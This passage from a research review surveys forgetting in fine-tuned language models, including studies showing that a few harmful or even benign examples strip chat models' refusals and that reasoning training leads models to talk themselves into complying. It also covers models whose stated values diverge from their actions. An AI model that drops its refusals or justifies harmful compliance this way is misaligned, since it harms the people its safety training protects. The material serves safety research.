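A change in format can also overshoot and then partly reverse. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained pretrained models on 20,480 long solutions to mathematics problems, making eight passes in 640 steps. Answers grew sharply longer early on and then gradually shorter. Scores on several tests of code, science and instruction following fell while the answers were longest and rose again afterwards. In Qwen 3 14B, instruction following was below its original 64.2% after the first pass (80 steps) but ended at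 68.9%. In InternLM 2.5 20B, it fell from 51.1% to 46.9% by the end. Testing Qwen after one pass would have shown forgetting that further training on the same data reversed. Because that training also taught the model to reason better, the recovery doesn't prove that the old ability was intact throughout.

### How a change of form passes for lost ability

*InstructReplay* taught three small assistants new facts from technical documents or biomedical articles, using 9,600 short questions and answers in each field. The table shows the average change after 300 steps.

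| Test | Change in score, points | Median words before | Median words after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions about form | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| Reasoning puzzles | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| Programming | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| Mathematics | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| Exam questions, no written answer | −0.4 | – | – |

The answers in the training data averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' earlier answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After fine-tuning, the models answered everything briefly. When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, a fine-tuned model wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter.

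On the reasoning puzzles, the scoring program could not extract a result from 45% of answers, up from 6%, which probably explains much of the loss. The drop in mathematics is harder to classify. A model solves a long problem by writing out the steps, and 42 words leave room for only a few of them. The skill may still be there, but the model no longer writes enough to use it. Brevity is only part of the change, however. On the instruction test, the rate at which models met length requirements fell by 11 points, while the rates for requirements on structure or specific content fell by at least 55 points.

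Across 60 fine-tuned models, those that gave shorter answers tended to have larger losses, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 on three of the tests. But brevity may not have caused the losses, because heavier training could both shorten answers and damage skills. In a second experiment, which comes closer to showing a cause, the researchers taught the same facts while keeping each model close to its own earlier answers to 9,600 general instructions. The average loss over the five tests shrank from 28.1 to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. However, two fifths of those instructions asked for mathematics or code, so this replay may have protected skills as well as the form of the answers.

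The stable exam score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the exam differs from the other tests in method as well as content. The researchers scored it by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, avoided this problem by testing the same content in two ways. In the knowledge version, the model completes a sentence such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction version, it picks the answer from a numbered list and gives its number. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on six tasks in a row, including summaries, code and arithmetic. On four general tests, average accuracy fell by 10.24 points in the instruction version and rose by 1.93 points in the knowledge version.

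In both versions, the researchers took the candidate answer with the highest probability, so rambling or unreadable output can't explain the difference. The models still favoured the right answer but had become worse at giving it as instructed. This is good evidence that the models retained the facts, but weaker evidence that only style changed, because matching an answer to its number in a list is itself a small skill.

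The contrast also appears in a newer model, though with a different test for each ability. In *SelfAug*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions from retrieved documents. Its score for following instructions fell from 71.9% to 45.1%, while its exam score fell only from 74.2% to 72.2%. Which skills suffered depended on the dataset. Training on one dataset lowered the mathematics score from 69.6% to 53.8% and the programming score by only 3 points. Training on another left mathematics level but lowered programming from 79.9% to 46.3%. A mismatch between the format of the training answers and the format each test requires could explain this reversal, although the scores alone can't confirm that. A general decline in reasoning is an unlikely explanation.

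### Twelve models with the same false loss

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, nearly reported forgetting that had not happened. They fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. A loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions appeared in all twelve fine-tuned versions they checked, and they took it for ordinary forgetting. But when they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. The loss appeared only when the models reasoned at length before answering, and the researchers withdrew their claim.

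The study also shows how much a missing final line can lower a model's score. The prompts asked for the answer on a separate last line, and the fine-tuned Qwen model left that line out of about a quarter of its responses. The table compares this model with the original, first on all questions and then only on responses that contained the line.

| Skill | Gap on all questions, points | Gap on answers with the requested line, points |
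| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | −9.6 | −0.2 |
| Commonsense | −6.6 | −4.0 |
| Logic | −5.3 | −3.2 |

Nearly all of the apparent loss in mathematics disappears, but more than half of the loss in the other two remains. The second comparison may make the fine-tuned model look better than it is, because the model could be more likely to end its answer in the right format when the question is easy.

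OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a counterexample, because repairing its answer format recovered little of the lost score. Before any repair, its Greek version omitted the final line in 83.5% of commonsense answers. A small dose of training on the answer format reduced this to 25.7%, but the commonsense score barely changed, from 53.7% to 53.3%, compared with the original model's 63.2%. An answer in the wrong form doesn't always count as wrong, because the scoring program searches the rest of the text when the line is missing. In mathematics, the same repair halved the omissions and raised the score from 74.6% to 78.6%, which recovered about a quarter of the drop from the original 90.7%.

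Chance in training can cause differences of this size too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and 10%, 41% and 3% of answers lacked the requested line. The run that seemed to have lost the most ability also ignored the format most often. A drop of a few points in a single run is therefore poor evidence of forgetting.

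Format and style can also hide a lack of skill. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on *LIMA*'s 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The chat version solved 14.7% of a set of test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the chat version's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version's in 0.24%. An automatic judge that favours conversational answers this strongly could miss the loss of a skill completely, or report a decline when a model had only become terse.

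### When restoring the old form no longer helps

If a change of form is hiding knowledge, restoring the old form should bring the knowledge back. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this by training the pretrained Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca instructions for ten passes. They then trained copies from different stages of that run on ordinary web text, with as many tokens as one pass through the instructions. This second training was meant to return the model to the kind of text it knew from pretraining, and it restored the model's predictions of other web text to about their original quality.

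Within a few steps, the model gave more than 95% of its probability to answers in the format the test required, and it stayed above that level for the rest of the run. The answer it favored within that format kept changing for much longer. During roughly the first four passes through the data, fine-tuning often lowered scores on two knowledge tests, but restoring the old form brought them back to the original level or higher. After that, the restored models stayed below the original. The researchers call the early losses pseudo forgetting and the late ones actual forgetting. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so at 256 per step the four passes took roughly 800 steps, compared with a handful for the change of format. In the 13-billion-parameter version, actual forgetting began after two passes.

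The order of events is clearer than the size of the losses. On the exam test, the smaller model's scores in the graph all lie between 41% and 47%, so the difference between recovery and failure is only a point or two. Some early restored models scored higher than the original, so the procedure did more than undo a change of form. The web text might have taught the models something useful for the tests. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing passages that Llama could already predict well.

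The late losses, labelled "actual forgetting", might also be recoverable. One round of web text failed to bring the answers back, but another method might have succeeded. Ten passes through the same instructions is a long run, and by the end the model had memorised much of the data and become more confident while its accuracy fell. The researchers suspect that memorisation and overconfidence both contributed to the loss of knowledge, but did not test either separately.

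### What a recovery test can prove

The least intrusive recovery test changes only the prompt. Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning interferes with how a model infers the task from its prompt. According to Palit and colleagues' summary, the three researchers showed that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. The Greek study's switch to a letter-only answer is one such test. If the model answers correctly after the switch, and the new prompt doesn't give the answer away, the weights must already contain what it needs, because only the prompt has changed.

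The original model also has to take the test with the new prompt, because an easier question could help both models equally. A new prompt can also lower scores. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for only a letter, the prompt clarified the commonsense result but would have been useless for logic problems with three possible answers, where the original model fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

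If prompting fails to restore a model's performance, that is weak evidence that the model has forgotten what it knew. When Jiang and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt to try to restore their model's performance, accuracy fell by a further 14.67 points on average, even though the knowledge version of the test showed that the model still had the facts.

They had more success when they intervened inside the model. They averaged the activity of the ten attention heads that mattered most for a task and used the result as an "instruction vector" for it. Adding the vector raised accuracy on a commonsense test from 24% to 68%, and removing it from a version that did well lowered accuracy from 52% to zero. In fine-tuned models, adding the vector could restore the ability to follow the corresponding instruction. Because the vector encodes the kind of task and not the answer to a particular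 question, these results support the view that new habits had suppressed the old ability without erasing it.

Brief retraining is a more powerful test, but harder to interpret because it changes the weights. In the best-known example, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model on statements about 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

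To see whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different stages, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the copy from the end of the last stage. Scoring was stricter after this retraining than before it, because the whole answer had to match, not just its first token.

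The model had lost the link between a question and the stored fact. A change of layout or length doesn't explain this, because the old and new questions had the same form, so format is only one of the things that can hide knowledge. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the original question training had, and seem to have undone that training. Freezing the lower layers, where much of this happened, raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

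Retraining may teach the content again instead of uncovering it. For arbitrary facts, testing on questions not used in retraining mostly rules this out. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a model that had lost the second birthday could not work it out from the first. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also retrained copies saved during pretraining, when the model was still learning about these people. A copy that had not learned the facts should score close to zero on the half not used in retraining.

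Testing a retrained model on questions left out of the retraining can't show whether it had kept a skill, because a model can learn a method from one set of equations and apply it to another. To find out, researchers need a control, which is a similar model that never had the skill and receives exactly the same retraining. Suppose a fine-tuned model solves 20% of a set of equations, and 70% after retraining on 100 examples. If the control also reaches 65%, the retraining alone explains nearly all of the recovery. If the control reaches only 25%, the first model must have kept something that made the skill easy to restore. The *ACLArena* experiment included such a control for its search skill, and the control's improvement accounted for most of the apparent recovery.

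If a model recovers old material without seeing any old examples, the test cannot have retaught it. The facts in Palit and colleagues' small transformer, for instance, returned during further training on new facts alone. Reteaching is especially hard to rule out for refusals, because a model can learn to decline a whole class of requests from a handful of examples. Even the best recovery test gives only a lower limit on what a model still stores. The 4% of answers that Zheng and colleagues could not recover may be erased, or a different test might recover them.

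## How few examples undo refusals, and what survives?

A model can lose its refusals within a few dozen update steps and still answer most of the questions it could answer before. In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that as few as ten training examples could remove most refusals from chat models of the time. The models kept most of their general ability. On MT-Bench, where another model rates conversational answers from 1 to 10, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 such examples.

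Ordinary data weakened refusals too, though less. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests and counted only replies that fully carried them out. One pass through Alpaca raised this harmful-compliance rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 7B chat. Dolly, another general instruction set, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. Alpaca also lowered GPT-3.5's MT-Bench score to 6.68, a bigger drop than the harmful data had caused. In this first study, data designed to weaken refusals produced the largest gap between the loss of refusals and the loss of general ability, while benign fine-tuning reduced both by a fair amount.

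Refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than the rest in both models, whichever benign dataset Qi and colleagues used. They suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less well, or that the pretraining text was uneven.

### A hundred ordinary examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much faster collapse with benign data. They used the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and made further versions of each with added safety training on 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 Alpaca examples for 25 update steps (five passes in batches of 20).

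The table gives percentages, averaged over two runs. The exam is MMLU, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model and added safety examples | Harmful compliance before | After 100 | After 5,000 | Exam score before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
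| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 73.7 | 68.7 | 48.5 |

With 100 Dolly examples instead, harmful compliance ended between 64.5% and 79.6%. In a version of Llama trained to refuse with DPO rather than SFT, harmful compliance rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples, and to 67.9% after 5,000. Refusal rates dropped sharply almost at once and then changed little, while exam scores kept falling.

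Guo and colleagues call this asymmetric fragility and contrast it with the roughly 10% loss they report on science questions. To measure that loss, they trained the models on SciQ, a set of school science questions, and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. Scores on questions about news articles fell from 46.2 to 39.8 in Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 in Qwen.

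The asymmetry is less clear in the exam scores, at least in Llama. The Llama version without added safety training lost 13.6 points after 100 examples, or 31% of its margin above chance, while Qwen lost only 9% of its margin. After 5,000 examples Llama was close to guessing, but this may overstate the damage to its knowledge, since its accuracy on the easy ARC science questions fell only from 82.2% to 55.4%. Llama could have lost some of its exam score because it became less able to pick an option.

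LoRA gives the clearest case of a model losing refusals but keeping its knowledge. Training Llama on 5,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA raised its harmful compliance from 6.2% to 44.8% but lowered its exam score only from 68.6% to 65.3%. The first 100 examples did not weaken its refusals. Qwen lost fewer refusals, ending at 9.1% compliance, although the Qwen versions with added safety training rose from 0% to 21.2% and 16.7%. Another method, ASAM, which steers training towards regions where small weight changes matter less, helped most versions at 100 examples but helped much less at 5,000.

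Increasing the number of safety examples from 256 to 10,000 made refusals only slightly more durable. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, the versions trained on 10,000 safety examples complied with harmful requests 7 to 12 percentage points less often than those trained on 256, but still did so more than half the time. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) likewise reports that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve refusals through later fine-tuning.

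The size of the collapse depends partly on the test. On a second set of harmful requests, StrongReject, Llama refused 44.8% as released, 90.5% after training on the 10,000 safety examples and 47.0% after further training on the 100 Alpaca examples. Benign fine-tuning erased almost all the gain from the added safety training on StrongReject, but on the main test it left the refusal rate far below that of the released model. An automatic judge scored the replies, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that such judges sometimes label meaningless text unsafe. This is a bigger concern for the 5,000-example runs, in which general ability fell heavily, than for the short ones.

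### Milder losses at lower learning rates

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on thirty times as many benign examples but weakened refusals much less. After three passes over 3,000 random Dolly examples, harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama. Their learning rate was 0.00002, against 0.00005 in the full fine-tuning runs by Guo and colleagues. This may explain part of the gap, since Qi and colleagues had already found that higher rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but the two groups also tested with different requests. In CapTrack, where the rates were lower still, DPO on legal data reduced refusals by at most 7.1%.

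A low learning rate does not fully protect refusals. *DataRx* (2026) reports that Mistral, which had the weakest refusals of the models tested, lost many of them even at a rate of 0.00002. Higher rates usually gave better accuracy on the new task, so users have a reason to choose them. Earlier studies may have underestimated the risk by testing strongly safety-trained models with cautious settings. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics alone substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, although harmful data weakened them more.

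The choice of benign examples also matters. Bach and colleagues ranked the Dolly examples by gradient size, a measure of how strongly each would change the model's weights. Training on the 20% with the largest gradients raised harmful compliance to 18.4% in Qwen and 15.1% in Llama, while training on the 20% closest to the median raised it only to 5.8% and 4.9%. Many of the large gradients came from short-answer tasks, where the target was a few words but the model would have written at length. So the same examples can change a model's answer format and make it refuse less. The models trained on large-gradient examples also moved closer to their pretrained versions, which had no refusal training.

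Selecting safer fine-tuning examples reduced the loss of refusals in most cases but never prevented it, at least at the learning rate used in this test. To check whether a few examples that a developer could remove did all the harm, Guo and colleagues used two published selection methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Harmful compliance in Llama still ended between 52.7% and 70.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples.

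### From recognising a request to refusing it

According to Guo and colleagues, benign fine-tuning disrupts the link between recognizing harm and refusing, but leaves the recognition in place. The model learns to represent harmful content in pretraining, and safety training then connects those representations to the words of a refusal through a narrow set of directions in the last layers.

The researchers measured how sensitive refusals are to small weight changes with the Fisher matrix. For each harmful request they took the gradient *g* of the log-probability of a refusal, the direction in weight space in which the refusal becomes likelier fastest. The matrix is

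*F* = average over requests of *g gᵀ*

For a small change Δ in the weights, the model's answers move away from the old ones by approximately

KL divergence ≈ ½ Δ*ᵀ F* Δ

The largest eigenvalue of *F*, λ, is called the sharpness. A step of length *a* in the most sensitive direction produces a divergence of ½λ*a*². If λ is 2, a step of 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.01, and if λ becomes 11.2 times as large, the same step produces 0.112. For comparison, the researchers computed the same quantities for correct answers to SciQ questions.

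Sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science answers. In the original model, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%. Added safety training then cut the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After the 100 Alpaca examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in the final-layer matrix that writes the layer's result back into the model's running state. For science answers, sharpness in that matrix rose by a factor of 1.2.

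These figures are weaker evidence for the cause than they look. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is close to zero, and it grows as the refusal becomes unlikely. Sharpness measured on refusals will therefore tend to fall when safety training succeeds and rise when refusals disappear, whatever the cause. The contrast between 11.2 and 1.2 may largely reflect the fact that the model had stopped refusing and could still answer science questions. By the formula, the hundredfold drop before benign fine-tuning should also have made refusals harder to disturb. The location of the rise is more informative, since sharpness rose only in the last layers.

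A second method reads the model's internal state after each layer as if that layer were the last, and compares the scores of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, so something in the model still favoured refusing, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher.

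The third test, activation patching, changes a model's internal state instead of only observing it. The researchers ran the safety-trained and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request, copied the internal state of one into the other at the point where the answer begins, and checked whether the model then favored refusal words or compliance words. Copying the safety-trained model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. Copying in the other direction removed that preference from the safety-trained model.

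A figure near 100% was almost guaranteed for the final-layer patch, because only a normalisation step and the conversion into word scores follow that layer, so copying its state copies nearly the whole output. The patches in earlier layers are more informative. They restored less, which means the later layers of the fine-tuned model shifted even a state taken from the safety-trained model towards compliance. That supports the account, although the patch covered only one position in the text and the later layers could still draw on all the others.

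Other groups have found the same split between recognising harmful requests and refusing them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in models that take audio input, but their detection of harmful content survived. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful and harmless requests were clearly separable inside Qwen 3 4B. The signal separating requests the model would refuse from those it would carry out was more fragile, and weakened after training on reasoning tasks.

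### Restored or retaught

Refusals also return quickly. In both model families, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 benign ones. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that what the models learned in safety training had survived. But ten examples may be enough to teach refusals from scratch, and testing this would require a control model that never had safety training.

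The recovered models mostly kept their exam scores. But after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and then recovery, the Llama and Qwen versions with 10,000 added safety examples did worse on yes/no questions about a passage, falling by 10.6 and 13.0 points respectively. Exam scores don't measure whether the recovered models had also started to refuse harmless requests.

After the 100 Alpaca examples, starting Llama's reply with an apology lowered its harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 added safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The apology did not change the weights, so it did not reteach the model to refuse. But a refusal is the natural way to continue after an apology, even for a model that has only read refusals in its pretraining text. That does not explain as easily why the two versions differ. The heavier safety training seems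 to have had more lasting effect, though both versions complied with most of the requests without the apology.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) provides better evidence that reasoning models retain a hidden refusal mechanism. Special prompts only partly restored refusals, but removing the internal components most involved in reasoning restored them fully, without any new refusal examples. The researchers conclude that the skills added in post-training respond so strongly to a harmful request that they mask the older refusal mechanism.

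### What reasoning training does to refusals

Training a model to reason about mathematics often weakens its refusals, even though the problems contain nothing that contradicts a refusal. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on three sets of mathematics problems. They counted a reply as harmful if its harm score was at least 3 out of 5, a lower threshold than Qi and colleagues had used. The share of harmful replies rose by about 1 percentage point on average after training on bare calculations or on a set of 500 problems, and by about 5 points after training on GSM8K, whose solutions take several steps. The change varied widely between models, from a slight improvement in OLMoE to a rise of 14 points in Mixtral.

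To test whether the reasoning itself was responsible, the researchers kept the same problem texts but trained the models only to copy information from them. Harmful replies then hardly changed (−0.05 points, against +5.27 with reasoning). The researchers also rewrote long solutions in two versions of similar length. One contained habits that save effort, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess or settling for part of what the instruction asks, and the other avoided them. Training on solutions with these habits increased harmful replies in all eight models, by up to 36 points. Training on solutions without them decreased harmful replies in five models, so length alone cannot explain the increase.

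Refusal and mathematical ability also share parts of the network. Yan and colleagues located the neurons most closely tied to refusing and switched them off. Harmful replies rose by 13 points, as expected, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18 points, compared with 7 when they switched off the same number of random neurons. Training that adjusts such neurons for mathematics may therefore also disturb refusals.

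Training on long written reasoning can also weaken refusals. Ren and colleagues compared models trained on the same mathematics questions and answers with and without the reasoning, and refusals weakened far more when it was included. Responses to harmful requests often began with a warning and then justified complying, for instance by concluding that the purpose was educational. This happened in 67.3% of responses after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before either kind of training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the same behaviour in other reasoning models and reports that training on a small amount of safety reasoning data largely corrects it.

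Part of this loss comes from reasoning before answering, not from forgetting. Qwen 3 models let the user switch written reasoning on or off, and in the 32-billion-parameter version, turning reasoning on raised the rate of harmful replies from 7.6% to 23.1% with the same weights. A model that starts to reason before every answer after further training may therefore refuse less even if it has not forgotten its refusals, so a fair comparison tests the original and trained models in the same mode.

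Here too, RL appears to erode refusals less than SFT does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reasoning training on about 1,400 harmful requests. RL with automatically checked answers lowered the rate of harmful replies by 3.2 points on average. In two publicly released models trained by SFT on written reasoning, the rate was 24.8 points higher than in the model they came from.

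Their theory explains when this should happen. RL with a penalty for moving away from the original model ends, in the ideal case, with each way of answering *r* having the probability

new probability of *r* = original probability of *r* × exp(success of *r* / β) / *Z*

where β is the strength of the penalty and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If safe and unsafe ways of answering succeed equally often, the same factors multiply both, and the share of safe answers stays as it was. If the unsafe ways earn more reward, that share shrinks. The proof thus assumes that safety and success are unrelated, and only experiments can show whether they are.

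The experiments are less reassuring for ordinary assistants than the average suggests, because much of the improvement came from a mathematics model that hardly refused anything to begin with. That model gave harmful replies to 62.6% of the largest set of requests before RL, and two versions of it gave them to 52.6% and 38.0% afterward. In the four other RL models, the rate on that set rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points. RL still raised the rate much less than SFT when both started from the same model. Qwen 2.5 32B gave harmful replies to 9.9% of these requests before training, 15.7% after RL, and 27.5% and 50.3% in the two SFT versions.

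*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also found that losses were strongest and most consistent with SFT, compared with RL and distillation from a stronger model. Its SFT models refused short, harmless ethical questions much more often than before and gave fewer correct answers. Like Gemma in CapTrack, they had become worse at telling when to refuse.

### Unsafe examples can be forgotten first

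If safety training comes last, the unsafe material is what disappears fastest. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, trained models on a mixture of unsafe examples, safe examples and useful tasks, then on safe examples alone. The unsafe examples were stereotyped answers, toxic text or harmful conversations. The forgetting rate was

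forgetting = word overlap with the training answer before safety training − overlap afterwards

LLaMA 7B forgot the unsafe examples at a clearly higher rate than the safe examples or the useful tasks, for all three kinds of unsafe material. The gap narrowed in smaller models and disappeared in the smallest, a version of GPT-2 with 334 million parameters. The researchers suspect that a small model cannot distinguish the kinds of content well enough to forget selectively.

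The gap also depended on what the safety data covered. When the safe examples dealt with a different kind of harm from the unsafe ones, the model forgot unsafe examples and useful tasks at a similar pace. The model first forgot the material that the new data contradicted, so it is unlikely that refusals are fragile simply because they concern safety. In benign fine-tuning, every example shows the model complying with a request, which may contradict its refusal training enough to weaken it.

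The forgotten material was hidden rather than erased. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly alternated training on the mixture with safety training. Each safety session removed the stereotyped answers, and training on the mixture again immediately brought them back. The model became more biased over the rounds. Safety training also damaged useful content, lowering a question-answering score from 82.4 to 75.7 in the experiment on bias.

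### Newer and larger models

The fastest collapse with benign data occurred in models released in 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues leave open whether it occurs at the scale of frontier models, and none of the other experiments settles this for the strongest systems of 2026. Qwen 2.5 32B also lost refusals after SFT, so quadrupling the size does not remove the problem. Among the eight models in Yan and colleagues, those that activate only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent large models do, lost fewer refusals on average after training on GSM8K than the others (3.6 points against 6.5). But Mixtral, which is in this group, lost the most of all eight.

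Current models also differ in their earlier training, which can matter even when they look alike after SFT. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave copies of a model either web text or safety-related text for the last stretch of pretraining, then the same post-training. In one test with Pythia, an older open model, that stretch was 500 million tokens. After SFT and DPO, the copy trained on safety text refused 69.1% of harmful requests, and the other copy refused 59.0%. Copies of another model also diverged after RL on number puzzles, though the one trained on safety text had started no higher.

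## How long do values last, apart from refusals?

A model can keep a value in one sense and lose it in another. An assistant trained to put honesty before comfort knows this principle if it can state it correctly, and endorses it if it advises other people to tell the truth. It acts on the principle if it tells a hopeful author that her novel is dull, and only this last test requires the assistant itself to choose honesty over pleasing someone.

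Refusal tests measure what a model does, and several models that had stopped refusing could still recognise a harmful request. A model can likewise still know or endorse other values after it stops acting on them. Many studies test only what a model knows or endorses, because questions are easier to write than situations with something at stake.

### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and wrote two sets of documents about it. In one set, the clerks follow a charter. A crew must be skilled enough, have made fewer than three voyages that week and hold any required speciality. Among the crews that qualify, the clerks choose the one with the fewest voyages that year. Further rules settle ties, and none of the rules depend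 on price. In the other set, the clerks maximise profit by choosing the crew with the lowest total price.

The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters. The researchers midtrained the pretrained model on 190 million tokens of one set of documents, mixed with an equal amount of general text. They midtrained a control model on general text only. All the models then went through ordinary instruction tuning and SFT on 8,192 examples of the assignment task. In the basic version, every example was ambiguous because the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. In the other version, the two motives led to different answers in 164 examples (2%), and the given answer in those examples went against the model's midtraining.

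The table shows how often, in per cent, the models made each choice when the charter and the price conflicted. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | Fine-tuning examples | Charter's crew | Cheapest crew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90 | 7 |
| Charter | 2% favour price | 13 | 82 |
| General text only | All ambiguous | 37 | 55 |
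| General text only | 2% favour price | 5 | 92 |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 5 | 92 |
| Profit | 2% favour charter | 38 | 46 |
| General text only | 2% favour charter | 77 | 9 |

The 164 examples cut rule-following choices from 90% to 13% and profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues call this a reversal in both directions, but the profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's.

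Comparison with the control model shows that the profit motive lasted better than the charter motive. The same 2% of examples cut the control model's own profit-seeking choices from 55% to 9%, so the profit-trained model's lead over it stayed at 37 points. The charter-trained model's lead shrank from 53 points to 8. In log-odds, the lead from the profit documents fell only from 2.5 to 2.3, while the lead from the charter documents fell from 3.0 to 1.1, about a third of its original size.

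The smaller models did not show this partial survival. In Gemma 3 27B, rule-following choices fell from 75% to 5%, below the control's 10%. In Gemma 3 12B, they fell from 65% to 9%, compared with 8% for the control. Profit-seeking choices also ended close to the control's in both models. More midtraining hardly helped. GLM-4.5-Air with a billion tokens of charter documents still followed the charter in only 17% of cases after training on the conflicting examples. Most of these results come from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little.

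The paper's main text gives two sizes for the conflicting data, 45,000 and 80,000 tokens. The 164 examples were each 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so they contain between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens in total, which is consistent with 80,000 but not 45,000. An appendix gives 180,000, which would require unusually long examples unless it counts both passes through the data. The model trained only on the answers, which made up about 2% of each example, or about 1,600 of the 80,000 tokens.

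Even so, the contrast between 190 million tokens and 80,000 makes the midtrained motive look weaker than it was. The documents described how clerks choose, whereas the examples trained the exact behaviour that the test measured. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so all the fine-tuning evidence about which motive to follow favoured the same one.

The new data weakened the motives even when it did not oppose them on balance. When 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured price and the rest were ambiguous, most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared.

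### Knowing the charter without following it

The model that had stopped following the charter could still identify its rules and still favoured them when questioned. Baines and colleagues compared two charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, one fine-tuned on ambiguous examples alone and the other with the 2% that favoured price included. They gave both a multiple-choice quiz on the seven rules for choosing a crew and asked them to explain how they would choose. They also asked about conflicts outside the invented world, such as one where a company's fairness policy promises the next order to a supplier but a competitor is cheaper. The two versions showed about equal knowledge of the rules and preferred rules to profit about equally often. In actual assignments, the version trained only on ambiguous examples followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other did so 13% of the time.

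This result may reflect a gap between what the model says and what it does, but the two kinds of test also differed in form. Every fine-tuning example was a list of voyages and crews with a one-line answer, and the behavioural test looked the same. The questions about knowledge and principles looked like ordinary conversation, which the fine-tuning examples did not include. The model may have learned a new habit for one kind of task without any change in what it would do elsewhere. Under either explanation, a developer who tested the model only in conversation would miss the change.

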